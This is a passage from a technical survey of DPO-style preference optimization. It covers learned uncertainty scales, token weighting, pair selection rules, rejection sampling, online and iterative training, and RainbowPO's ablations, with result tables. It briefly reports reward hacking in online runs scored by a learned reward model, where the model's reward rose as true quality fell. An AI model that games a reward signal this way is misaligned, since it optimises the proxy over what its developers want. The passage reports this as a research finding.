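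Ratings DPO needs a rating gap for every pair. The maximum-likelihood version doesn't, because its two terms are separate, and it still beat DPO when half the pairs had no ratings. None of the three losses uses the absolute ratings, so each treats a pair of excellent answers the same as a pair of poor ones with the same rating gap.

### Dividing by a learned uncertainty

Khorasani and colleagues combine a margin with a scale for each prompt. Their margin is $\tau k$, where $k$ is the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, as annotators recorded it. They divide by a learned scale $q(x)$, which stays between 0.5 and 2, in one of two ways:

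$$\frac{z}{q(x)}-\tau k\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{z-\tau k}{q(x)}$$

Both forms include the factor $1/q(x)$ inside the link. With $\tau=1$, $k=2$ and an uncertain prompt with $q=2$, the pair's weight in the first form reaches 0.5 at a scaled gap of 4, so uncertainty raises the threshold. In the second form, the threshold stays at 2, and uncertainty only makes the loss less steep around it. The second form seems more sensible for unreliable judgments because it doesn't require a wider gap where people are less sure. In the experiments, neither form was consistently better.

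Learning $q$ is the hard part, because doubling both the reward gap and the noise leaves every preference probability unchanged. One comparison therefore can't separate the two, and about 97 percent of the prompts had only one distinct pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues instead train five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and record each pilot's reward gaps on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict $q$ from the prompt, and its output stays fixed while the final model trains.

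The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first column gives wins against DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts with a reward model as judge, and the second gives the LC win rate on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as judge:

| Training | Wins against DPO | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 16.4 |
| DPO with strength margin | 54.8 | – |
| DPO with margin and learned scale | 55.8 | – |
| SimPO | 58.9 | 15.3 |
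| Length-normalized DPO with margin | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO with margin and learned scale | 65.3 | 21.6 |

The last two rows show the effect of the learned scale alone. In a direct comparison, the model with the scale won 57.7 percent of the time, with a confidence interval of 54.3 to 61.0. Without length normalization, the scale added only about one point, although that run used a scale taken from pilot runs on models with 1 billion parameters. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that, under simple assumptions, summed log-ratios give a larger $q$ to prompts whose answers vary more in length, even if nothing else differs, an error that averaging removes.

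All these models were trained with a single seed, so the interval reflects variation from the choice of prompts but not between training runs. The matched budget of 150 updates also excludes the pilots, which took 1,133 updates in total, more than seven times as many as the final model. DPO and SimPO did not get this extra computation.

It is also unclear whether $q$ measures uncertainty. In one alternative for the 1-billion-parameter model, the network predicted how much annotators disagreed. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with actual disagreement, yet the resulting model won 54.4 percent of comparisons with DPO. The pilot-based scale won 55.9 percent with the same form of the loss, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

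Learning the scale together with the model failed more obviously. Most gaps were still below their margins, so the gap minus the margin was negative, and dividing it by a larger $q$ reduced the loss. The scale therefore rose to an average of 1.99, almost its upper limit, and no longer distinguished between prompts. The result was not clearly better than leaving the scale at 1.

### Which tokens count

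DPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens equally, although a wrong number may decide a comparison and the words around it may not matter. Token-level methods put a weight $\omega_t$ on each token:

$$s(x,y)=\beta\sum_t\omega_t\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling DPO) estimates these weights with two contrasting models, one steered toward preferred answers and one toward rejected ones. If the first gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.2, the ratio is 3. In the simplest form of the method, the token's weight would then be 3 in a preferred answer and 1/3 in a rejected one. The two models can be obtained by prompting, which requires extra forward passes, or by training, which requires two more training runs. The weights depend on how the two models differ, so if their answers differ mainly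 in length or formatting, the weights will emphasize those features.

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains only on tokens whose probability is at or below the answer's average. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so it trains only on the last two. The model being trained has already computed these probabilities, so the selection needs no extra models or passes. It kept about 40 percent of tokens at the start of training and 45 to 49 percent at the end.

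The rule works as a cheap substitute for gradient size, because improbable tokens tend to have larger gradients. The table compares LC win rates:

| Starting model | SimPO | ConfPO | DPO | DPO with ConfPO's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 27.1 | 28.9 | 18.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3 base | 27.0 | 28.3 | 25.4 | 29.4 |
| Mistral instruct | 37.0 | 39.1 | 36.1 | – |
| Llama 3 instruct | 48.8 | 49.1 | 43.8 | – |

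ConfPO beats SimPO by 0.3 to 2.1 points, but Yoon and colleagues chose new values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for ConfPO while running SimPO at its published ones. ConfPO beats DPO by more, 4.0 and 5.2 points. Some of its lead over DPO may come from length, since summing over 40 percent of the tokens reduces a 200-token difference between two answers to about 80. SimPO already averages over tokens, so it has less to gain from this.

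Selecting the same share of tokens at random lowered SimPO's win rate, compared with using all tokens, to 23.3 on Mistral base and 24.0 on Llama 3 base, so the choice of tokens matters. Training only on the high-confidence tokens improved the answers little or not at all, even though the model learned to rank the training pairs by those tokens.

Low confidence is still an imperfect sign that a token is important. A model can assign high confidence to a false statement, and ConfPO would then skip the token that most needs correcting. Attention-based weights are another option, and the section on interference covers how they interact with length normalization.

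## Preference data: who writes the answers and which pairs are kept

Weighting changes how much a pair counts, but it can't add a good answer that the dataset lacks. Whoever builds the dataset decides which model writes the answers, how many it writes per prompt, who scores them and which two to keep. These decisions often affect the result more than the choice of loss does.

### From prompts to pairs

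Usually, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or a language-model judge scores them, and a rule picks two. Most rules take the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and differ only in which answer they reject. Best-against-worst rejects the lowest-scoring answer, and best-against-random picks one of the others at random.

If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, we can calculate what each rule yields on average. The unit is one standard deviation of the scores:

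| Answers per prompt | Preferred answer, above the mean | Gap, best against worst | Gap, best against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 1.88 |

Pairing the best sampled answer with the worst and pairing it with a random one give the same preferred answers, which improve as more answers are sampled. With 16 answers, the gap between preferred and rejected answers is almost twice as large for best-against-worst as for best-against-random. If the gap mattered much, best-against-worst should perform clearly better. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Khaki and colleagues (2024) in which the two rules performed about equally well on several tasks.

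### Rejection sampling toward the optimal policy

RSO replaces the selection rule with a random one. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that DPO estimates the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by maximum likelihood, which calls for pairs sampled from $\pi^*$. Ordinary datasets instead contain answers from the SFT model or unrelated models.

Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly before training, but its formula, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, allows an indirect method. One samples from the reference model and keeps each answer with probability

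$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward for the prompt. The reference model supplies the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the acceptance step supplies $e^{r/\beta}$, so the answers that survive follow $\pi^*$. The partition function never enters.

As an algorithm, RSO works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the available comparisons.
2. Sample many answers per prompt from the SFT model and score them.
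3. Use the highest score among the remaining answers as $r_{\max}$, and accept each answer with the probability above.
4. Repeat step 3 on the remaining answers until enough have passed.
5. Pair the accepted answers, let the reward model label each pair, and train on the pairs.

With $\beta=0.5$ and scores of 3, 2.5 and 1, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.02. A very small $\beta$ keeps only the top answers, and a very large one keeps nearly everything, which amounts to sampling from the SFT model. Because step 3 uses the best score found instead of the true maximum and removes accepted answers from the pool, the accepted answers are only approximately samples from $\pi^*$.

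The argument for RSO depends on data being limited, because with unlimited comparisons the source of the pairs would not matter for the logistic loss under the Bradley-Terry model. RSO concentrates the available comparisons on the kind of answer that the trained model should end up writing. It also makes the reward model's mistakes more harmful, since an answer with a wrongly high score is likely to be accepted. The section on *RainbowPO* covers RSO combined with length normalization.

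### Fresh answers: rounds and online sampling

RSO still samples answers only once, from the SFT model, so the dataset matches the model's own answers less closely as training proceeds. Iterative DPO addresses this mismatch by training in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a judge scores them, and DPO trains on the new pairs, usually with the current model as the new reference. Online DPO samples new answers at every training step. WPO corrects for the mismatch by weighting the existing pairs instead of sampling new answers.

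New rejected answers alone may not help much. Pan and colleagues analyze a version of online DPO that keeps the preferred answers fixed and has the model being trained write the rejected ones. While the scaled gaps are small, the downward pushes on the rejected answers cancel on average, because the expected gradient of a model's log-probability over its own samples is zero. Training then reduces to SFT on the preferred answers, as in Chen and Yuille's result for the start of training, but with a weak pull toward the reference.

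They tested this on Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model. On UltraFeedback prompts, further SFT on the best answers raised the LC win rate from 12.7 to 35.8, and online DPO with the same preferred answers raised it to 37.6. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, SFT reached 18.7 and online DPO reached 19.0. SFT therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain, at least when the preferred answers are much better than the model's own.

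In another of their tests, mixing in a small share of rejected answers written by the model itself had a larger effect. With good preferred answers, a share of 10 percent raised the LC win rate from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20 percent gave 39.2. With poor preferred answers, 10 percent raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by about 2 points in the runs with good preferred answers. The approximation to SFT ignores changes in the pairs' weights, so it can't explain why a 10 percent mixture beat fully online rejected answers.

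### NVIDIA's framework

NVIDIA ran the most controlled comparison of these options. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, start from one loss that covers several methods:

$$\mathbb{D}\Big[\beta(\rho_1-\rho_2)\;\Big\|\;\eta\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the model's scaled gap $a$ and the right side is a target gap $b$, which comes from a reward model's scores multiplied by $\eta$. The distance $\mathbb{D}$ is either half the squared difference or a KL divergence between two preference probabilities:

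$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[a\,\|\,b]=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

If the target $b$ is infinite, $\sigma(b)=1$ and the KL distance becomes $-\log\sigma(a)$, which is DPO's loss. Using the same finite target for all pairs gives cDPO, and using the squared distance with a target of 1/2 gives IPO. Sun and colleagues also list SimPO without a margin, using an imagined reference whose log-probability is proportional to length. This match is inexact because such a reference adds or subtracts a fixed amount per token, while SimPO divides by the number of tokens.

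The loss extends to $K$ answers per prompt. For the squared distance, one first subtracts from each answer's value the average over the other $K-1$ answers, which removes the partition function. Write $R_k=\eta\,r(x,y_k)-\beta\rho_k$ for the reward of answer $k$ minus its KL penalty. Up to a constant factor, a gradient step then pushes up the log-probability of answer $k$ by

$$R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}R_j$$

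When the answers are fresh samples from the model, this is the same update as leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO). REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. RLOO uses the leave-one-out average as the baseline.

The KL version converts the $K$ target rewards and the $K$ implicit rewards into probabilities with a softmax, and pushes each answer by the difference. Suppose four answers have rewards of 5, 3, 2 and 2, $\eta=1$, and training has just begun:

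| Reward | Push, squared distance (RLOO) | Push, KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.67 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.21 |

The KL push can't exceed 1 in size, while the squared push grows with the spread of the rewards. This may explain why several of the 70-billion-parameter runs with online squared loss crashed and none of the KL runs did.

### A known judge as ground truth

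Benchmarks usually apply different standards from those used to label a model's training data, which makes algorithms harder to compare. Sun and colleagues removed this mismatch by treating the scores of one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as ground truth, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the final models. They started from Llama 3 8B and 70B, fine-tuned both on 100,000 answers (SFT), and used another 120,000 prompts from real chat logs for preference training. The SFT model wrote several answers to each prompt, and each pair consisted of the best answer and a random one.

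The table gives the percentage of wins against the SFT model on 1,024 held-out prompts. The 8B figures are averages of three runs, with 95 percent intervals within 3 points either way. The 70B figures come from single runs.

| Training | Answers in the loss | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 2 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO, offline | 2 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO, offline | – | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| KL distance, offline | 2 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
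| KL distance, offline | 4 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Squared distance, offline | 2 | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Squared distance, offline | 4 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| KL distance, online | 4 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared distance, online (RLOO) | 4 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| KL distance, online, learned reward model | 4 | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| Squared distance, online, learned reward model | 4 | 57.3 | 52.6 |

DPO, SimPO and the KL distance finished within 3 points of one another at both sizes, while KTO and the squared distance did worse. Using four answers instead of two in the offline loss had no consistent effect. Online sampling improved results in every matched pair of runs, by 8.4 and 8.6 points for the KL distance. The online 70B runs lasted at most 250 steps, about 13 percent of one pass over the prompts, so the advantage didn't come from seeing more prompts.

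The online runs used the true judge to score each new answer, which is impossible when the truth is human opinion. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated them with reward models trained on the preference dataset. On the 8B model, online training then won only 57.3 percent of the time, 13 points less than offline DPO on the same dataset. The benefit of online sampling thus depends on the judge that scores the samples. Here, the reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, which is known as reward hacking.

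Rounds brought the largest gains:

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, offline DPO | 68.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| 70B, offline KL distance | 75.9 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| 70B, online KL distance | 85.7 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

By the third round, offline training matched online training on these prompts but remained slightly behind on AlpacaEval's, at 92.2 against 93.8. Resetting the reference each round acts much like a smaller $\beta$, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the KL runs had a tuned $\beta$ from the start. The later offline rounds also used 150,000 new prompts. No run trained on those prompts without new answers, so the effect of resampling itself remains uncertain.

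*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites a 2025 comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that refreshing the answer-writing model every few updates worked as well as fully online training and much better than offline training. Working in rounds is also more efficient than fully online training, because a server can generate all the answers for a round in parallel.

### The preferred answer or the gap

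Pan and colleagues varied the selection rule, which NVIDIA's study had held fixed. They used a reward model to rank five answers per prompt. On UltraFeedback, with the best answer always used as the preferred one, changing the rejected answer from second-best to worst raised the LC win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst answer always used as the rejected one, changing the preferred answer from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

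A better preferred answer also widens the gap to a fixed rejected one, so this comparison favors the preferred answer. They therefore built datasets that control both quantities. Scores come from the reward model, and higher is better:

| Data | Mean score of preferred answers | Mean gap | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same preferred answers, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
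| Worse answers, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Better answers, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same preferred answers, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Worse answers, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Better preferred answers raised win rate by 8.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons where the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers stayed nearly constant. A wider gap raised it by only 1.4 and 0.8 points when the preferred answers were identical. Per point of reward score, improving the preferred answers raised win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, and widening the gap raised it by less than 1. The differences on other benchmarks were smaller. GSM8K changed by 0.7 points and MMLU by 3 between the two large-gap datasets whose preferred answers differ in quality.

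To explain the result, Pan and colleagues derive DPO's optimum without the Bradley-Terry assumption. If preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They argue that rejected answers matter little because an answer that almost never appears among the preferred ones has a ratio near zero, however often it appears among the rejected ones. They also think it unreasonable to expect a model to produce answers much better than the preferred ones it was trained on.

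That last claim doesn't follow from the formula at the usual values of $\beta$. Suppose that 30 percent of preferred answers show their working, compared with 20 percent of both the rejected answers and the reference model's answers. At $\beta=1$, the optimal model shows its working 30 percent of the time, the same share as in the preferred answers. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10 and the share rises to 98 percent. DPO with a small $\beta$ can therefore move the frequency of a trait far outside the range found in the two sets of answers.

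### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that preference training can improve a model even when both answers are worse than its own. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between the answers (the delta) can be enough, even where imitating the preferred answer would harm the model.

Their simplest test counts bold section headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The experiment confirms that the model learns from the difference between the paired answers, but it also shows that DPO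 can push a trait far beyond its level in the preferred answers.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. A small model wrote every preferred answer and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, with no judge at all. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the SFT model started at 57.2:

| Preferred over rejected | Score of the model writing preferred answers | Tülu after DPO |
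|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | – | 63.0 |

Tülu 3's data came from much larger models and used about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. The cheaper Qwen pairs, labeled by model size, matched it. They also matched the original preference data of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the same institute (55.0 against 54.8). Labeling the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o instead made little difference to the average score (62.9, against 63.4 when labeled by model size), as the two methods agreed on 80.5 percent of pairs.

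A model with a weaker average score than the student can still be better at some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, while the student, a Tülu model, scored only 31.2, so some of Qwen's answers were better than the student's. GSM8K gives cleaner evidence that a weaker model's answers can help. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 there against Tülu's 76.0, yet training on its answers raised Tülu to 79.8.

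Geng and colleagues prove a version of the claim for logistic regression. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the true one. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one gives a direction that points partly toward the true vector. This direction also contains both teachers' errors, but in high dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors and rarely make those worse. Training for too long adds the teachers' errors to the student, so the guarantee covers a limited number of steps.

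They then built datasets from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Raising the quality of the preferred answers helped until they matched the student's own level, but added little beyond that. Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model, while the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The student became less likely to produce either answer during that training, so it may have learned to avoid good answers.

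This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that the preferred answer mattered most. The results differ partly because Pan and colleagues found large effects on a chat benchmark, while Geng and colleagues average over tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. For each level of preferred answer, Geng and colleagues also report the result from whichever available rejected answers worked best, so a narrow quality gap between preferred and rejected answers seldom limits the result. In both studies, preferred answers well below the student's level limit the gain, and widening an already large gap does little.

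### Selecting what the model has not yet learned

A reward gap describes the answers but not the model that will train on them. A pair with a wide gap is of little use if the model already separates the answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two considerations in a score called alignment potential:

$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big|$$

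Here $r$ comes from a reward model and $s$ is the language model's own score. DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, so $s$ is SimPO's score instead. The absolute values guard against bad labels. In one pair, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the pair would score 11.7 and seem extremely useful. With them it scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. But the rule also discards pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong.

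Training on the 40 percent of pairs ranked highest by this score gave an LC win rate 2.5 to 6.2 points higher than training on a random 40 percent, across Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Huang and colleagues also prove that always choosing the pair furthest from its target takes less than half as many steps as uniform sampling. The proof uses the true reward and a separate parameter for every answer, so it doesn't apply to $M_{AP}$ on a real language model.

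### Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) combines most of these choices. It replaces the reward with an answer's expected win rate against the current model's answers, which remains well defined when preferences are cyclic. It aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The practical version runs DPO in rounds and lacks the formal guarantee.

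Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented this version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each of three rounds, the model writes five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o rates them from 0 to 6 alongside an answer of its own. Answers rated at least 5 become preferred, and those rated at least two points lower become rejected. The required gap is one point when the model's answer beats GPT-4o's. Each round also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's LC win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3, compared with 37.0 for offline DPO.

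The number of sampled answers had no clear effect:

| Answers sampled per prompt | Pairs kept | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,733 | 44.9 |
| 3 | 28,346 | 46.0 |
| 5 | 68,524 | 43.9 |
| 7 | 68,819 | 44.2 |

This is consistent with the calculation for best-of-several sampling. GPT-4o's answer is always in the pool and the threshold is fixed, so the preferred answers averaged 5.8 to 5.9 in every run. More samples added pairs without improving them. Raising the required rating gap from one to five points cut the dataset from 148,764 pairs to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0.

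Removing GPT-4o's answers from the pool lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points, and always preferring them lowered it by 8.7. Leaving out pairs from earlier rounds lowered it by 9.9 points compared with a matched run. These are single runs, and the same two-point rating gap gave 43.9 in one pipeline and 37.7 in another. GPT-4o was also the teacher, judge and opponent, and a judge tends to favor text like its own. Removing its answers lowered the raw win rate by only 0.9 points, so the evidence for their value depends heavily on the length correction.

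### Changing the data and the loss together

In NVIDIA's 8B runs, the choice among DPO, SimPO and the KL distance changed the win rate by 2.5 points, online sampling changed it by 8, and two further rounds changed it by 15. The data therefore matter more than the choice among well-tuned losses of this kind. A poor loss can still hurt results as much as better data would help. At 70B, KTO finished 13 points behind DPO on comparable offline data.

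The same study shows that the gain from online sampling depends on the loss. With four answers, the squared-distance loss gained 17.8 points from online sampling at 8B but only 2.4 at 70B, while the KL-distance loss gained about 8.5 at both sizes. The loss that benefits more therefore changes between the two models, although the 70B figures come from single runs.

Huang and colleagues crossed three sources of extra data with two losses. Each run began with pairs for 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and added 10,000 more. The added prompts came either from UltraFeedback or from a model that rewrote existing prompts, with the best pairs selected by reward gap or by alignment potential. The table shows LC win rates:

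| Added pairs | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, SimPO | Gemma 2, DPO | Gemma 2, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.8 | 28.5 | 54.0 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 42.7 | 35.8 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| rewritten, by reward gap | 40.0 | 41.1 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| rewritten, by alignment potential | 42.8 | 43.8 | 63.9 | 66.9 |

On Llama 3, replacing the UltraFeedback addition with rewritten prompts chosen by reward gap lowered DPO's score by 2.7 points and raised SimPO's by 5.4. This changed the gap between the two methods by about 8 points: DPO led by 7 with the UltraFeedback addition, and SimPO led by 1 with the rewritten prompts. On Gemma 2, the gap changed by less than half a point. The paper does not report variation between training runs, so the size of the Llama effect is uncertain.

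Most other studies of preference data vary the data but not the loss. Pan and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues used DPO's loss throughout, and Geng and colleagues checked only that their weak pairs also work with SimPO. It is therefore unknown whether a margin or length normalization in the loss changes how much a wide gap between the two answers, or a better preferred answer, helps.

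## RainbowPO: seven changes tested alone and together

Most papers on DPO variants compare one new change with plain DPO, so they can't show whether the change still helps when combined with others. RainbowPO (Zhao et al., ICLR 2025) tested seven kinds of change on one model and one dataset, then combined the best of them. It is named after Rainbow, a 2018 study by Hessel and colleagues that combined improvements to Deep Q-Networks, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

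### The combined loss

The loss that holds the changes together is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^*}\left[f\left(\phi(x)\left[\frac{\beta}{|y_w|^{\eta}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|^{\eta}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The exponent $\eta$ switches length normalization on or off, and $\phi(x)$ is the entropy-based factor from MallowsPO. The policy $\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}$ blends the SFT model with a hypothetical model that has a constant per-token gap. The dataset $\mathcal{D}^*$ contains either ordinary pairs or pairs from rejection sampling. The formula has no SFT term, which Zhao and colleagues tested as a separate addition.

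The final method, RainbowPO, uses length normalization, reference mixing and contextual scaling. It keeps the logistic link and the ordinary pairs, with $\beta=10$, $\alpha=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.1$. If $g_\theta$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the per-token gaps of the trained model and the SFT model, the printed loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\phi(x)\big[10\,g_\theta-2.5\,g_{\text{ref}}-0.075\big]\Big)$$

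Length-normalized DPO with the same $\beta$ would subtract $10\,g_{\text{ref}}$, so RainbowPO keeps a quarter of the reference's influence. The constant 0.075 has almost no effect, since with $\phi=1$ it raises a pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.52 when the other two terms cancel. Under the printed loss, then, mixing mostly weakens the reference. If the code instead follows the paper's definition of the imagined model, the constant is 0.75 and the weight is 0.68.

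### One model, one dataset and two judges

The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has an LC win rate of 22.92 on AlpacaEval 2. It wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The pairs stayed fixed during training, which lasted three epochs unless stated otherwise.

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B Instruct each judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo agrees with human verdicts in 68.5 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B Instruct in 67.5 percent, so there is little reason to trust one much more than the other.

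The row labeled "base model" in the paper's results is the model after DPO training, which scores 41.88, not the starting model. DPO alone therefore accounts for 19 of the 29 points between the starting model and RainbowPO, which scores 51.66.

Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings greedily, adjusting only the one that mattered most to each added change and keeping their earlier choices. They say they searched over $\beta$ with the learning rate fixed when they added length normalization. But their hyperparameter list gives a learning rate of 3e-7 for every run without length normalization and 1e-6 for every run with it. Each gain from length normalization therefore includes the effect of more than tripling the learning rate.

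### Each change added to plain DPO

The first row gives DPO's scores, and the other rows give the difference from DPO in percentage points:

| Change | GPT-4, LC | GPT-4, raw | Llama, LC | Llama, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.88 | 42.29 | 57.78 | 57.96 |
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +0.08 | +3.59 | +0.98 |
| Reference mixing | −1.70 | −1.04 | +2.89 | −0.01 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | −0.85 | +2.28 | −0.06 |
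| Squared link (IPO) | −2.35 | −3.22 | +0.35 | −1.62 |
| Margin | −0.18 | −2.44 | +1.23 | −1.55 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | +0.21 | +1.08 | −1.94 |

Only length normalization raised all four scores, and it also shortened answers by 10 percent. Zhao and colleagues compare the changes by their average gain across the four scores. Mixing, contextual scaling and rejection sampling each gain less than 0.2 points on average, far too little to establish an effect. For the squared link, they report an average of −1.21, but the four differences average −1.71.

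A separate search over $\beta$ for the squared link settled on 0.001. At that value, IPO's target is a gap of 500 between the two log-ratios, so the constraint was very loose. The squared link still did worse than the logistic link on three of the four scores. Tang and colleagues found the two links about equal on summaries, and neither study gives a reason to prefer the squared one.

The margin row used $\gamma=0.001$ and $\beta=0.005$. A margin of 0.001 changes the initial weight of a pair only from 0.5 to 0.50025, so the row mainly shows the effect of halving $\beta$ from DPO's 0.01. Zhao and colleagues tested the margin more directly in a separate sweep. They kept DPO's best $\beta$ and raised the margin in steps from 0 to 0.5, and performance fell steadily.

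The mixing row has a similar problem. Mixing scored 1.70 points below DPO, but setting $\alpha=1$ turns it back into DPO, so a full search over $\alpha$ could have scored that low only by chance. The run used $\alpha=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the same values as the length-normalized runs. Zhao and colleagues probably found these values with length normalization and reused them here. If so, the row understates how well plain DPO can perform with mixing.

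Contextual scaling also changes more than the balance between prompts. The factor $\phi$ does not average 1; in the earlier entropy examples it was 2.5 and 4.1. The runs with and without scaling used the same $\beta$, so unless the code rescales $\phi$, adding it also makes $\beta$ several times larger. A run with a constant factor of the same average size would separate the two effects. (The printed formula for $\phi$ sums the entropies over all tokens. This would make $\phi$ negative for a long answer and reverse the training signal, so the code presumably takes an average.)

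For rejection sampling, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reward in RSO's acceptance rule with an answer's percentile among all answers to the same prompt, because reward scores vary more on some prompts than on others. The best temperature was 0.2, which gives an answer at the 50th percentile an 8 percent chance of being accepted. Accepted answers average near the 81st percentile, so even the less preferred answer in a pair is usually fairly good.

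### The same changes added to length-normalized DPO

The next set of runs started from length-normalized DPO, which scored 44.27 with GPT-4 as judge and 61.37 with Llama. Comparing them with the runs above gives the interaction between length normalization and each other change. Mixing, for instance, changed GPT-4's score by −1.70 on plain DPO and by +3.18 on length-normalized DPO, so the interaction is $3.18-(-1.70)=+4.88$. All the figures are LC win rates:

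| Change | Gain with length normalization, GPT-4 | Interaction, GPT-4 | Gain with length normalization, Llama | Interaction, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mixing | +3.18 | +4.88 | +0.54 | −2.35 |
| Contextual scaling | +1.65 | +2.39 | +0.51 | −1.77 |
| Margin | −1.50 | −1.32 | −0.38 | −1.61 |
| Rejection sampling | −1.05 | −2.04 | −0.34 | −1.42 |

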